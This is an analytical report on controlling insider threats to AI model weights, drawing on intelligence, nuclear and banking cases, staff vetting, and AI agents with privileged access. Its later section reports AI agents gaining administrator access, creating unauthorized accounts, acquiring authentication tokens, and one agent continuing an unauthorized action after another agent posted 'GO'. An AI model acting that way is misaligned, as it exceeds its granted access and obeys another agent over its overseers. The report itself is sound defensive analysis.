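One folder, which held the final versions of the tools, is a useful comparison for model weights because it was several terabytes. The task force believed with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have it. The folder was better protected, WikiLeaks had published older versions of tools when better ones were stored there, and the folder's size made it harder to export. This is only weak evidence that size protects weights, because if the thief took 34 terabytes, several more would not have been much of an obstacle.

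Joshua Schulte, a former developer at the centre, was tried twice for the theft. ITPro's *CIA Vault 7 leak blamed on "woefully lax" attitude to cyber security* reports that the CIA report became evidence, and that his lawyers argued security was so poor that hundreds of employees or contractors might have had access. The first jury could not agree on the main charges in 2020. A second jury convicted him in July 2022, and in February 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison, a term that also covered possession of child sexual abuse images.

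Prosecutors said that managers had withdrawn Schulte's administrator privileges before the theft, but he had left an administrator session open. He used it to restore his access, copied a backup, returned the system to its earlier state and deleted log files. If separate people had controlled the backups and the logs, he would have had two more people to get past. Individual passwords would also have made it easier to prove who had done what, which helps innocent administrators as well as prosecutors.

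### One man on both sides of the trade at Barings

Banks separate the people who make trades from the people who settle them. After a trader agrees to buy or sell something, settlement staff, often called the back office, confirm the deal with the other party, pay for it and compare the bank's records with the exchange's. A trader who loses money should not be able to hide the loss, because an outsider has a record of the same deal.

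Barings, a British merchant bank, let Nick Leeson run both trading and settlement at its futures business in Singapore. From 1992 he hid losses in error account 88888, and he had a computer consultant remove the account from most of the reports sent to London. Internal auditors warned in 1994 that he could make trades and then have them recorded as he wished. They recommended that he give up his settlement duties, but he kept them.

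Barings' losses stood at £827 million on 27 February 1995, the day after administrators took over, and reached £927 million once the administrators had closed all the positions, according to Human Factors 101's *Barings Bank*. Most of the losses occurred that year, and a quarter occurred on a single day. The Board of Banking Supervision published the official inquiry's findings in July as *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995). In a debate recorded in Hansard (1995), Lord Eatwell cited the inquiry to blame a "total management failure" as well as Leeson's concealed trading. That is a fair reading, since managers had received the auditors' warning and still sent Singapore the money Leeson asked for.

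The collapse of Barings is strong evidence that combining trading and settlement is dangerous. It is weaker evidence of how well separation works, because one collapse can't show how many frauds other banks prevented. Separation requires a second team, which banks of any size already pay for.

When someone steals weights, nobody sends the developer a statement confirming receipt of a copy. The developer can instead compare two records that different teams keep. Suppose one day's approvals allow 2 TB of weights and 30 GB of test results to leave the storage network, but a counter on the network equipment shows that 2.23 TB left. The storage team cannot change this counter. The extra 200 GB equals a tenth of the model's size, enough to matter under RAND's assumption.

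A bank can usually make this comparison overnight, but a thief could finish copying model weights in that time, so a developer should compare the records every few minutes and stop unapproved transfers. The method also catches unauthorized jobs if someone outside the scheduling team compares the processors' usage counters with the list of approved jobs.

### A trader who knew the checks at Société Générale

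Société Générale, one of France's largest banks, separated trading from settlement, but its trader Jérôme Kerviel still built up unauthorized positions of about €50 billion by January 2008. The bank lost €4.9 billion when it sold them.

Kerviel had begun his career in the department that recorded and checked traders' deals. When he made a large real bet, he entered a fictitious trade that appeared to offset the risk. He chose types of trade that the bank did not confirm immediately, and cancelled or replaced each trade before anyone checked with the supposed counterparty. When controllers asked questions, he gave them technical explanations and, sometimes, forged emails.

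The bank's own inspectors reported in May 2008 that its systems had raised more than 70 alerts about Kerviel's trades. Control staff had generally followed their procedures but seldom checked whether his answers were true. Staff uncovered the fraud after they questioned an unusually large exposure and found that the bank Kerviel had named as the other party did not recognise the trade.

A court convicted Kerviel in 2010. He has always said that his managers knew what he was doing and tolerated it while he made money. In 2016 an appeal court cut the damages he owed from €4.9 billion to €1 million because the bank's own failings had contributed to the loss.

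The Kerviel case shows how formally separate duties can fail as a control when the checkers depend on the person they are checking. At an AI developer, a reviewer who asks an engineer why she copied a checkpoint should verify her answer with the owner of the job the copy was for. The reviewer should also look at requests withdrawn or changed shortly before a review, since Kerviel relied on cancellations. When someone moves from security monitoring to research, the developer can allow the move but should change any alert threshold that the person knows and could exploit.

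### Two weeks away from the desk

Kerviel took only a few days of holiday in 2007. Some frauds need daily attention, and a colleague covering his desk might have asked about the fictitious trades.

In December 1996, the US Federal Reserve issued guidance to bank supervisors advising banks to keep employees in sensitive positions, such as trading and wire transfers, away from their duties for at least two consecutive weeks a year, and to prevent them from doing the work remotely. During that time, someone else does the job, answers queries and looks for discrepancies. Two weeks is about 4% of a year, and most employees would take the time as holiday anyway, so the main burden is training a substitute.

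Leave would do little against someone who has already copied a model, because the thief has no ongoing scheme to maintain. Snowden even used time off to escape. He told his employer he needed two weeks of unpaid medical leave, flew to Hong Kong four days later, and had about two weeks before anyone started looking for him.

Mandatory leave could still reveal schemes that continue over time, such as a slow transfer, a secret job on the cluster or an alert that an administrator silences by hand each morning. A developer should suspend the absent person's accounts and cancel their sessions, and the substitute should come from outside their immediate circle. Identity, storage and log administrators are the best people to start with. Even if all of them are honest, the developer learns whether anyone else can do their jobs.

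There is little public evidence on how often mandatory leave uncovers fraud. Mandatory leave makes sense as a cheap additional check, but a developer should not count it as theft prevention.

### Research without a chain of command

The CIA task force blamed a culture that had too often put creativity and collaboration ahead of security. Its remedy was separate compartments with strict need-to-know access, which would hamper AI researchers who need to share ideas.

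Compartments also conflict with the nuclear rule. An approver can recognise a false reason for opening a checkpoint only if she knows what the project is doing, so telling fewer people about each project leaves fewer colleagues who can catch a wrong act. A sensible compromise is to put weights, keys and export tools in compartments but let approvers learn about the work. This protects the files and keeps the second signature meaningful, though it leaves algorithmic secrets more exposed.

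The state also enforces the controls in nuclear units and intelligence agencies. An airman who breaks the main requirements of the two-person rule can be punished under military law. The NSA's auditors could inspect its machine rooms and report to Congress. A private AI developer can dismiss or sue an administrator, but its staff are civilians who can resign and join a competitor. No government department runs its clusters, gives its staff orders or replaces an executive who ignores the rules.

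A developer should therefore rely less on obedience and more on software that blocks an action until it has a second approval. Even with state authority, neither the NSA nor the CIA had put in place the controls it needed. The table sorts the practices by how well they suit model weights.

| Practice | Field | How well it carries over | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two qualified people present for repairs to machines that hold weights | Nuclear | Directly | The work is physical, infrequent and easy to watch |
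| Reporting any moment when one person could have acted alone | Nuclear | Directly | Software can find the gap before a theft |
| Tamper seals, with the spares held by someone else | Nuclear | Directly, for hardware only | A broken seal shows entry, but reading a file leaves no mark on it |
| Two people for any transfer to removable media | Intelligence | Directly | Such transfers should be rare, and every copy made this way has to pass the check |
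| Two administrators working together | Intelligence | With changes | Routine jobs are too numerous, so the rule should cover exceptional access and changes to permissions |
| Separate trading and settlement teams | Finance | With changes | Theft has no counterparty, so independent counters must supply the second record, within minutes |
| Mandatory leave | Finance | With changes | It can expose a continuing scheme but not a finished copy, and the developer must suspend accounts |
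| Strict need-to-know compartments | Intelligence | With changes | They suit files and tools, but dividing ideas slows research and leaves fewer competent approvers |
| Counting the stock to detect theft | Nuclear | Poorly | The original stays in place after someone copies it |
| A second person for every use | Nuclear | Poorly | Researchers and automated jobs use the weights all day |
| Reliance on military discipline | Nuclear | Poorly | A private employer cannot prosecute its staff, and they are free to leave |

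## How far should a developer vet and monitor its own staff?

A second person's approval is only as reliable as that person's judgement and honesty, so the Air Force lets only people with a reliability certification serve on two-person teams. American civilian programmes screen people for nuclear, defence and biological work in similar ways. A developer could adopt parts of these programmes for staff who can access its model weights. However, there is little evidence that the programmes identify malicious insiders, and they can discourage honest staff from speaking up.

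### Three official programmes

The US Department of Energy runs a Human Reliability Program for people who work with nuclear weapons and the material for them. *Human Reliability Program*, in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR), sets out its rules.

eCFR's *Procedures* requires companies that hold classified government information to run an insider-threat programme. The minimum standards in NRC's *Insider Threat Program for Licensees* include monitoring what people do on classified computer systems. The Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020) also requires cleared staff to report activities such as foreign travel and contacts.

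The third programme grew out of the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. Congress then required a federal check on everyone with access to the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, under rules now found in eCFR's *Restricting access to select agents and toxins; security risk assessments*. Federal Register's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2012) created a top tier that includes anthrax, Ebola and smallpox. Laboratories that hold these agents must also assess each person before giving them access and keep monitoring them afterwards.

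| | Human Reliability Program | Cleared contractors | Top-tier pathogens |
|---|---|---|---|
| People covered | Those who handle, guard or transport nuclear explosives or the most sensitive quantities of nuclear material, or know weak points in their protection during transport | Staff with access to classified information | Anyone who has a pathogen or could get hold of one |
| Checks | Security clearance, physical and mental health, drugs and alcohol, the supervisor's view of their behaviour | Government background investigation, foreign travel and contacts, activity on classified systems | Criminal record, terrorist links and immigration status, then work history, references and colleagues' reports |
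| Frequency | Every year, with random drug and alcohol tests at least once in 12 months | Staff report as things happen, and the company inspects its own programme at least once a year | Federal approval lasts up to three years, with monitoring by the laboratory in between |
| Decision | A federal site manager, with a hearing before a judge and a final review by an under secretary | The government decides on clearances, and a senior company official runs the insider-threat programme | A federal agency approves access, and the laboratory's responsible official can end it |

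A developer could use the pathogen rule's definition of access, which includes the ability to gain possession and so would cover identity administrators. The nuclear programme's focus on people who know the weak points suggests also vetting the people who administer exercises, even those with no access to real files.

Before adding a job to the nuclear vetting programme, managers must consider whether other controls would make vetting unnecessary, and use those controls if practicable. A developer should also consider other controls first. If it removes an administrator's ability to access the weights alone, it no longer has a reason to examine that person's private life.

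### Do the checks find insiders?

CERT, a security research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has collected insider cases for more than two decades. In 2005, it and the US Secret Service published a study of 49 acts of computer sabotage by insiders. Most of the saboteurs had a grievance over an event at work, and most had already behaved in ways that worried people around them. In CERT's cases of stolen trade secrets, many employees took the material within about a month of leaving.

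These findings make resignations and disputes sensible times to review someone's access. But many employees fall out with a manager and resign without taking anything, and CERT started with people who had already done harm, so the findings don't show how well the warning signs predict theft.

The anthrax case has the same problem of hindsight. The FBI concluded in 2008 that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at an Army laboratory, had sent the letters. He killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. KUNC's *Army Could Have Prevented Anthrax Attacks* (2011) reports that a panel of behavioural experts later decided the attacks could have been anticipated and prevented. A separate review, however, had found that the scientific evidence alone did not prove Ivins was responsible.

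Ivins had named a psychiatrist on his disclosure forms. She had seen a dangerous side of him, but background investigators never interviewed her or read her records, CBS News reported. It also reported that the Army did not require periodic reinvestigations of its laboratory staff until 2009. If the panel was right about Ivins, the most obvious failure was that nobody followed up on what he had disclosed. That is an argument for developers to read the forms they already collect before adding new tests. The panel's members also rejected the idea that a bioterrorist profile exists, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012).

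The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity's *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009) found very little evidence that the extra checks in formal reliability programmes identify people who pose an insider threat. Psychological tests can detect major mental illness, but the board thought it extremely difficult, if not impossible, to use them to identify someone who means harm. It found credit checks almost meaningless for a workforce that ranges from graduate students to senior professors.

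The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) was slightly more positive about integrity tests, which are questionnaires about honesty and past conduct. Research suggests these tests can predict ordinary misconduct at work, such as petty theft. But the council knew of no studies linking the results to the kinds of betrayal that matter in national security.

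Neither review shows that vetting is useless. Insider attacks are so rare that a check could work fairly well without anyone being able to prove it, and a check that deterred every thief would leave no cases to count. But a developer that spends heavily on vetting is relying on a plausible but unproven benefit. The council also warned that an employer that trusts its screening may drop other protections and suffer more theft as a result.

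### Fifty false alarms

Suppose a developer has 5,000 staff, two of whom are malicious. It buys a monitor that flags 90% of malicious people and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. The expected numbers are:

- true flags: 2 × 0.90 = 1.8
- false flags: 4,998 × 0.01 ≈ 50
- share of flags that are right: 1.8 ÷ (1.8 + 50) ≈ 3.5%

The monitor flags about 28 honest people for every malicious one, despite its apparent accuracy. For half the flags to be right, it could wrongly flag only about one honest person in 2,800.

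Running the monitor more often makes this worse. If it flags employees afresh every month, with the same error rate and independent mistakes, it will raise about 600 false alarms a year, and an honest employee will have about an 11% chance of being flagged at least once in that year.

Polygraphs have the same weakness. The National Research Council described a hypothetical test of 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. If the examiners set the test to catch eight of the spies, 1,606 people would fail it. If they set it to fail only about 40 loyal employees, eight of the ten spies would pass.

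Monitoring fewer people reduces false alarms but may not make each flag more reliable. If the developer watches only the 100 people who can reach the weights, it can expect about one false flag instead of 50. If both malicious employees are among those 100, about 65% of the flags will be right. But if malicious people are no more common in that group than elsewhere, the share stays at 3.5%. The best reason to watch this small group is that its members can do the most damage and a reviewer has time to look at each flag properly.

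A second check helps more if it uses different information. Suppose a reviewer compares each flag with the person's assigned work, and this clears 90% of the honest people but also wrongly clears 10% of the malicious ones. About five false flags and 1.6 true ones remain, which is enough to justify an investigation, even though roughly three in four of the people investigated would be innocent.

### What to do with a flag

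If the monitor flags a storage administrator for reading checkpoints at two in the morning, the reviewer should start by checking the repair records and asking the owner of the job, since questioning the administrator first would warn a real thief. If nothing explains the activity, the developer can immediately suspend his access to the weights but keep him in his position, with pay, while it investigates.

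The nuclear programme works similarly. Under eCFR rules, temporary removal is a precaution. It doesn't mean that someone is unfit for the work, and it isn't in itself a reason to cut their pay. A manager must confirm the removal in writing within five business days. If the site manager later revokes the certification, the person receives the reasons and can ask for a hearing, with a lawyer present. Two managers must agree before someone is tested on suspicion of drug or alcohol use, which limits what one hostile supervisor can do.

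Under the same rules, any doubt counts against the individual. That is sensible for access to weights, because the developer can restore access later, but it would be a bad rule for dismissals. The security team should therefore decide on access, and someone outside that team should decide whether the person keeps their job.

Vetting also needs an appeal process. By 2009 the government had refused 192 of 31,349 applications to work with dangerous pathogens, according to the National Research Council. Of those refused, 58 appealed and 22 won, even though they could appeal only on the ground of factual error. The advisory board took the low refusal rate to mean that laboratories were already screening people well. The council's safer reading was, in effect, that the rate could equally mean the check was too lenient, because nobody knew how many applicants were risky.

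### Privacy, nationality and lost recruits

People in the nuclear programme must report any condition that needs medication or treatment, and see a clinician before returning from five days of sick leave. At a private company, such a rule could lead an engineer with depression to avoid treatment, which would be bad for her and leave the developer knowing less about her health. The rule could also be illegal. The Americans with Disabilities Act generally lets employers require medical examinations of current staff only when the job makes them necessary, and the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 stops most private employers from using lie detectors to screen staff. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance* notes that the requirement for some laboratories to assess their staff does not override employment or privacy law.

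A developer can avoid much of this by watching systems more closely than people. A weight server's log shows who read a file and where it went. Reading employees' private messages reveals far more about them and, because the evidence on behavioural signs is weak, probably much less about any threat to the weights.

Congress wrote a nationality bar into law for access to dangerous pathogens, but an AI developer has no such law behind it. Under the pathogen rules, citizens of countries that the US government says sponsor terrorism cannot have access unless they are permanent residents, according to the Federal Select Agent Program. Cases like the recorder found at OpenAI make screening by nationality tempting for AI developers too. The recorder's accused owner is Saudi and denies spying for his government.

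Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by national origin. The Immigration and Nationality Act also forbids companies to discriminate by citizenship status against citizens, many permanent residents, refugees and people granted asylum when hiring or dismissing staff. Both laws have exceptions for security requirements that the government imposes, but not for a company's own preference for citizens. Under export controls, showing some technology to a foreign national inside the United States can require a licence, but an employer can break the law by checking its staff too zealously. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a federal claim that its export checks had placed unnecessary demands on permanent residents.

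Nationality is also a poor predictor. A study cited by the National Research Council found that 58% of Americans who began spying after 1990 had relatives or close friends abroad. The group was so small that the 7% who spied only for money amounted to one person. More importantly, the figure doesn't show how likely people with such ties are to spy. If 2,000 of the developer's 5,000 staff had close relatives overseas, and both malicious employees were among them, 1,998 of the 2,000 would still be innocent.

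Relatives abroad can expose an employee to threats. A developer can respond by offering confidential help and requiring a second approver for everyone in the same role.

The advisory board feared that heavy vetting would also drive the most talented young scientists, who have the most choice, into fields with fewer rules. It added that isolating the remaining researchers from their peers might increase the insider threat. The board had no measurements of either effect, but AI researchers have at least as many other employers to choose from as those scientists, and many AI researchers are foreign nationals.

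### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Monitoring can also silence people, and a dispute at OpenAI shows that outsiders find it hard to judge whether it has. Around the start of October 2026, the company dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR, the non-profit that investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

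OpenAI said on 1 October that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures, according to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*. In a fuller statement on 9 October, published by Financial Express, OpenAI's research leaders said the investigation had uncovered a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had described, but did not say what the breach was. They said the decisions had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, and that the company forgives good-faith mistakes.

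In an open letter published the day before, the researchers said they had acted in good faith and within the company's norms at the time, and denied leaking to the news site The Information. They warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak and unsure what they could discuss with outside experts. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reported that they also urged OpenAI not to use the case as a pretext for abandoning its commitment to outside safety auditors. OpenAI said it was completing contracts with such auditors.

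The three researchers gave different accounts of why they were fired. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak said OpenAI told him it was because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. Balesni said he was told he talked too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said the company cited her access to an executive's inbox. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked, and that she then opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive immediately.

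The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI may have good reasons for keeping the details private, and the researchers have an obvious interest in their own version. Either way, an employee who can't tell which conversation led to Korbak losing his job will find it safest to avoid all such conversations. There was a similar case in 2024, when OpenAI reportedly dismissed two other safety researchers over alleged leaks, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*.

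If Wang's account is accurate, a permission that expired automatically would have prevented both the mistake and the argument about it. Written rules on what staff may tell an outside evaluator would have helped in the other two cases, either by preventing a breach or by making it easy to prove. A developer can also give dismissed staff the specific reasons in writing, as the nuclear programme does when it revokes a certification, without publishing them.

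### A reporting route the security team does not run

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some employees who report dangers from the most capable AI models. It covers staff whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which include weight thefts that lead to death or injury. Security engineers may therefore qualify, but an accountant who reports the same danger probably does not.

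The developer may not retaliate against an employee who reports a concern to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who used it.

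That list of recipients does not include outside evaluators such as METR, so SB 53 seems to offer little protection for what a researcher tells one. It could still protect the researcher for also raising the same concern with a manager.

A reporting route is anonymous only if the people who monitor staff cannot see who uses it. If it runs on the company's own accounts, an identity administrator could look up the sender, and the insider-threat team might flag the message as a leak. The developer can instead hire an outside law firm to run the service on the firm's own systems and report to a board committee. Staff should be able to reach it from their own phones. Staff at cleared defence contractors can already use similar hotlines, which federal agencies run for security concerns. Federal regulations (eCFR) require the contractors to tell their staff about them.

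A thief might claim to be a whistleblower, as Nickolas Sharp did after stealing from Ubiquiti. The service should therefore accept descriptions of a problem but never weights, keys or bulk files. For example, an engineer can report that an executive has a standing exemption from the controls on weight storage without attaching anything from that storage. If the investigators need proof, they can obtain it themselves with the board's authority.

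The developer also has to stop managers from using security investigations to punish whistleblowers. A reviewer appointed by the board could check the evidence before the developer dismisses anyone for mishandling information. The reviewer would have to examine every such case, because reviewing only whistleblowers' cases would reveal who they are.

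## What changes when AI agents hold privileged access?

An AI agent is a program that carries out actions chosen by a model, such as running a command or editing a file. AI developers can use agents to write training code, repair clusters and review requests for access. Each of these jobs needs an account with permissions. An agent that repairs the storage system could therefore damage or copy a model, just as a storage administrator could. It might do so because of a fault in its training, a bad instruction or manipulation by an outsider.

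Martin and Mercer argue that their definition of an insider works equally well for AI if "entity" replaces "person". They point out that organisations often deploy AI because it can process far more data than people can, so it tends to have broad access. In its risk assessments, Anthropic also considers how a model with powerful access inside an organisation might use that access.

Martin and Mercer could find few real examples in 2025. OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to part of the company's own cloud in July 2026, during a hacking evaluation that OpenAI ran with reduced safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. Milder problems had already appeared in everyday work. In February 2026, NDTV quoted an Anthropic report that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had aggressively acquired authentication tokens (digital passes to an account) during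 internal pilot use.

### An account for each agent

If an AI agent repairs a failed machine using the on-call engineer's account, it can reach everything she can, and the log will attribute its commands to her. The developer should instead create an account for that one repair. The account should be able to restart the machine and read its fault reports, but not obtain the key to the weights, and it should expire when the repair ends. The log should record the agent, its model version and the engineer responsible for it.

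Least privilege and expiring permissions are in some ways easier to apply to agents than to people. An engineer who had to request permission for every small task would soon look for a way to avoid asking, but software can grant and revoke an agent's permissions hundreds of times a day.

Time limits on privileged access restrict agents less than people, because agents work faster. In four hours, an engineer who types a command every 30 seconds runs 480 commands, while an agent that runs one every second runs 14,400. An agent's permission should therefore also limit how many actions it can take and how much data it can read.

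Martin and Mercer warn that an AI might persuade a systems manager to widen its access by claiming that it cannot finish its task otherwise. The manager should check the claim with whoever assigned the task, as he would if a colleague made it.

### Vetting, deterrence and dismissal

According to Martin and Mercer, none of the usual checks on job applicants, such as criminal records and work history, transfers directly to AI. They suggest substitutes, including tests before deployment and a review of the training data. They also compare the model card, a document that describes a model's purpose and performance, to a CV.

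Testers can learn more about a model than an interviewer can about a person, because they can repeat the same situation as often as they like. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes simulated tasks that gave models a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, while the newer Astra never did. No vetting programme for people produces such a direct comparison. However, OpenAI ran these tests itself and based them on an incident it already knew about, so they are weaker evidence of how Astra would behave in an unfamiliar situation.

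A model's behaviour also depends on its instructions and the software around it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that attempts to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when a model ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product. A developer therefore has to test the combination of model, instructions and software it will use, and retest it whenever any part changes. Martin and Mercer note that upgrades to a system already in use may get less scrutiny than the original did.

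Deterrence is poorly suited to AI agents because they have no salary or liberty to lose. Martin and Mercer would instead try to deter outsiders from manipulating an agent, by persuading them that the attempt would fail and become public.

Decommissioning an AI agent is the equivalent of dismissing an employee, but shutting down one agent achieves little if hundreds of others run the same model. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model at the centre of the incident, along with models derived from it. Its responders had also removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, according to OpenAI's technical report. Martin and Mercer list exit procedures for people but not for AI, which seems a mistake. When an agent finishes its work, the developer should cancel its credentials and look for any accounts it has left behind.

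Nevo's calculation assumes that 50 people each decide independently whether to steal the weights, but agents that run the same model can all share a flaw. Suppose 50 agents run one model, and there is a 2% chance that it has a flaw that would lead every copy to steal the weights. The chance of at least one thief falls from 64% to 2%. But if one agent would steal the weights, all of them would, so requiring a second agent's approval gives no protection.

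### Two reviewers, one mistake

Real reviewers fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose each of two reviewers misses a bad request with probability m. If their misses are independent, both miss it with probability m². If they tend to miss the same requests, the correlation r measures how strongly, from 0 for independent misses to 1 for identical ones. The variance of a miss is m(1 − m), so the covariance between the two reviewers' misses is r times that amount. Adding it to m² gives

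P(both miss) = m² + r·m(1 − m).

With m = 0.1, the results are:

| Correlation r | Both miss the request | The second misses what the first missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

At r = 1, the second reviewer catches nothing that the first one missed. Even a careless person can be more useful than a second copy of a good model. If human approvers pass 30% of bad requests, as in the earlier example, and their misses are independent of the AI's, a human and the AI together miss 0.1 × 0.3 = 3%. Two copies of the AI miss more than that when r is above about 0.22.

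Using a different company's model gives only limited protection against shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. After allowing for other factors, models from the same company agreed only about two to seven percentage points more often than models from different companies. More accurate models agreed more, so the problem may grow as models improve.

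Adding models does not necessarily help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, so letting any reviewer block a request might catch more bad requests, but it could also block many honest ones. If each of 15 independent reviewers wrongly refused 5% of honest requests, together they would block 54% of them.

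None of these figures is r. Kim and colleagues measured whether two models chose the same wrong answer when both erred, but an approver facing a bad request can make only one mistake, approving it. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) comes closer to measuring r, reporting correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. But an unexpected event makes all forecasters wrong in the same direction, which would raise the correlation even if their reasoning shared no flaw.

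A developer that plants bad requests to measure reviewers' carelessness can use the same results to estimate r. If two reviewers each miss 20 of 200 planted requests, and 11 of those are the same requests, the joint miss rate is 5.5% and r is 0.5. People trying to deceive the reviewers should write some of the planted requests, because a real attacker would look for a weakness the two share.

### When an AI may count as the second party

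An agent acts for someone, so the developer should record who is responsible for each agent and, when an action requires two people, count those people rather than their accounts. If an engineer has one agent request a file and another approve it, she has approved her own request. Using models from two companies reduces the risk that both agents make the same mistake, but she still controls both agents.

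| Who requests | Who approves | Enough for access to weights? | Enough for routine work that is easy to undo? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer's agent | The same engineer | No | No, if the task needs two parties |
| An engineer's agent | Another agent she controls | No | No, if the task needs two parties |
| An engineer's agent | A copy of the same model that another team runs | No | Only if tests show a low r |
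| An engineer's agent | A different model that another team runs | No | Yes, after testing |
| An engineer's agent | A qualified colleague | Yes | Yes |

The middle rows are a matter of judgement. Martin and Mercer suggest having models from different vendors check one another, as colleagues might. Even at an r of 0.5, this would cut missed requests from 10% to 5.5%. That is worthwhile when the developer can reverse a mistake, but it is a poor basis for letting someone copy a model, change the list of approvers or delete a log. A person other than the requester should approve those actions, and an AI can also review and refuse them.

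The other team also has to control the AI reviewer's instructions. The unreviewed change to Grok's prompt altered its answers to the public, and a similar change could make an AI reviewer approve everything.

Approval should also come through software that checks who gave it. In the July incident, one of OpenAI's agents stopped because it recognised that an action was unauthorized. Another agent, which had no authority over it, posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission and continued. Some agents refused to take part in the attack, so agents built in the same way do not always make the same decision, and a developer cannot rely on a request reaching an agent that will refuse it.

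AI review may work better as an extra barrier than as a replacement for human review. OpenAI offers a feature in which a second model reviews actions that need elevated permissions. When OpenAI tested this reviewer on records from the incident, it found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each case it tested. The agents did not face the reviewer during the incident, so the test does not show how they would have responded to a refusal.

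Anthropic found that its staff had sometimes dismissed correct automated warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, which left those tasks in use for too long. When an AI reviewer refuses a request, someone other than the requester should therefore decide whether to overrule it, and should record the reason.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic say they changed

OpenAI had locked down the weights of the research model and closely related models by 23 July. Six days later it shut down another checkpoint from the same family, which shows that a developer can overlook a copy. It moved the checkpoints to restricted storage, removed available copies from their original research locations and began changing the encryption keys. Fortune (2026) reported that researchers no longer had access to the model.

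OpenAI then tightened access to other models. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced stronger protection and encryption for the weights of its more capable models and tighter limits on the tools and networks those models could use. OpenAI also paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

OpenAI said on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had reduced standing privileges and removed shared services that might be vulnerable. A significant number of research jobs were still on hold at the time. OpenAI also described new controls meant to stop a job from changing its own network limits, which separates the job bound by a control from the control's owner. It is writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting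 it. The largest paused run resumed on 28 August.

OpenAI previously monitored only its "highest risk workloads" closely, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company now estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. That much overhead is a reason to give agents less access in the first place.

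Anthropic made most of its changes before July. Its security team began a company-wide effort in early April, partly because internal use of agents had outgrown traditional access controls. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. It cut standing access to weights, blocked outgoing traffic from its clusters by default, and required internal services to verify one another's identity. These measures did not prevent the July incidents, which took place in an outside evaluator's environment. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reported that in August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low".

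Anthropic now isolates the most autonomous agents it uses internally or has classifiers check their actions. It also automatically reviews changes to its infrastructure code before they take effect. The company did not say in its August post whether this review replaces a colleague's approval or adds to it. For code that controls access to the weights, a colleague should still have to approve each change, particularly if one Claude model wrote it and another reviews it.

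## Which controls do developers report, and who checks them?

Outsiders learn about most of these controls from the developers themselves. Some statements describe controls already in use, some are commitments to follow a rule, and others are goals that the company may miss or change.

### Five developers' statements

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) described a service that required several people to approve access to storage holding model weights and limited how long that access lasted. An outside security firm had also tested the research environment. In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had restricted which employees could discuss sensitive projects.

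Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) recommends a RAND security level for each dangerous ability a model might reach, up to SL4 for a model that could automate AI research. Under Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025), Meta would give only a small number of experts access to a model at the highest risk level and would protect it from theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. xAI claims in its *Risk Management Framework* (2025) that its security can stop a motivated attacker without state backing from stealing critical information about its models.

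| Developer | Two-party authorization | Limits on weight access | Insider programme | Outside testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Reported: a second employee approves each request | Reported: access expires, and the network caps outgoing data | Planned in 2024: a programme that encourages staff to report risks. Goal: AI review of central logs by January 2027 | Reported: audits and penetration tests. Commitment: a yearly outside review of whether it followed its own procedures |
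| OpenAI | Reported in 2024: several approvals | Reported in 2026: fewer standing privileges and stronger encryption | Press report in 2025: limits on who may discuss sensitive projects | Reported in 2024: a penetration test by an outside firm |
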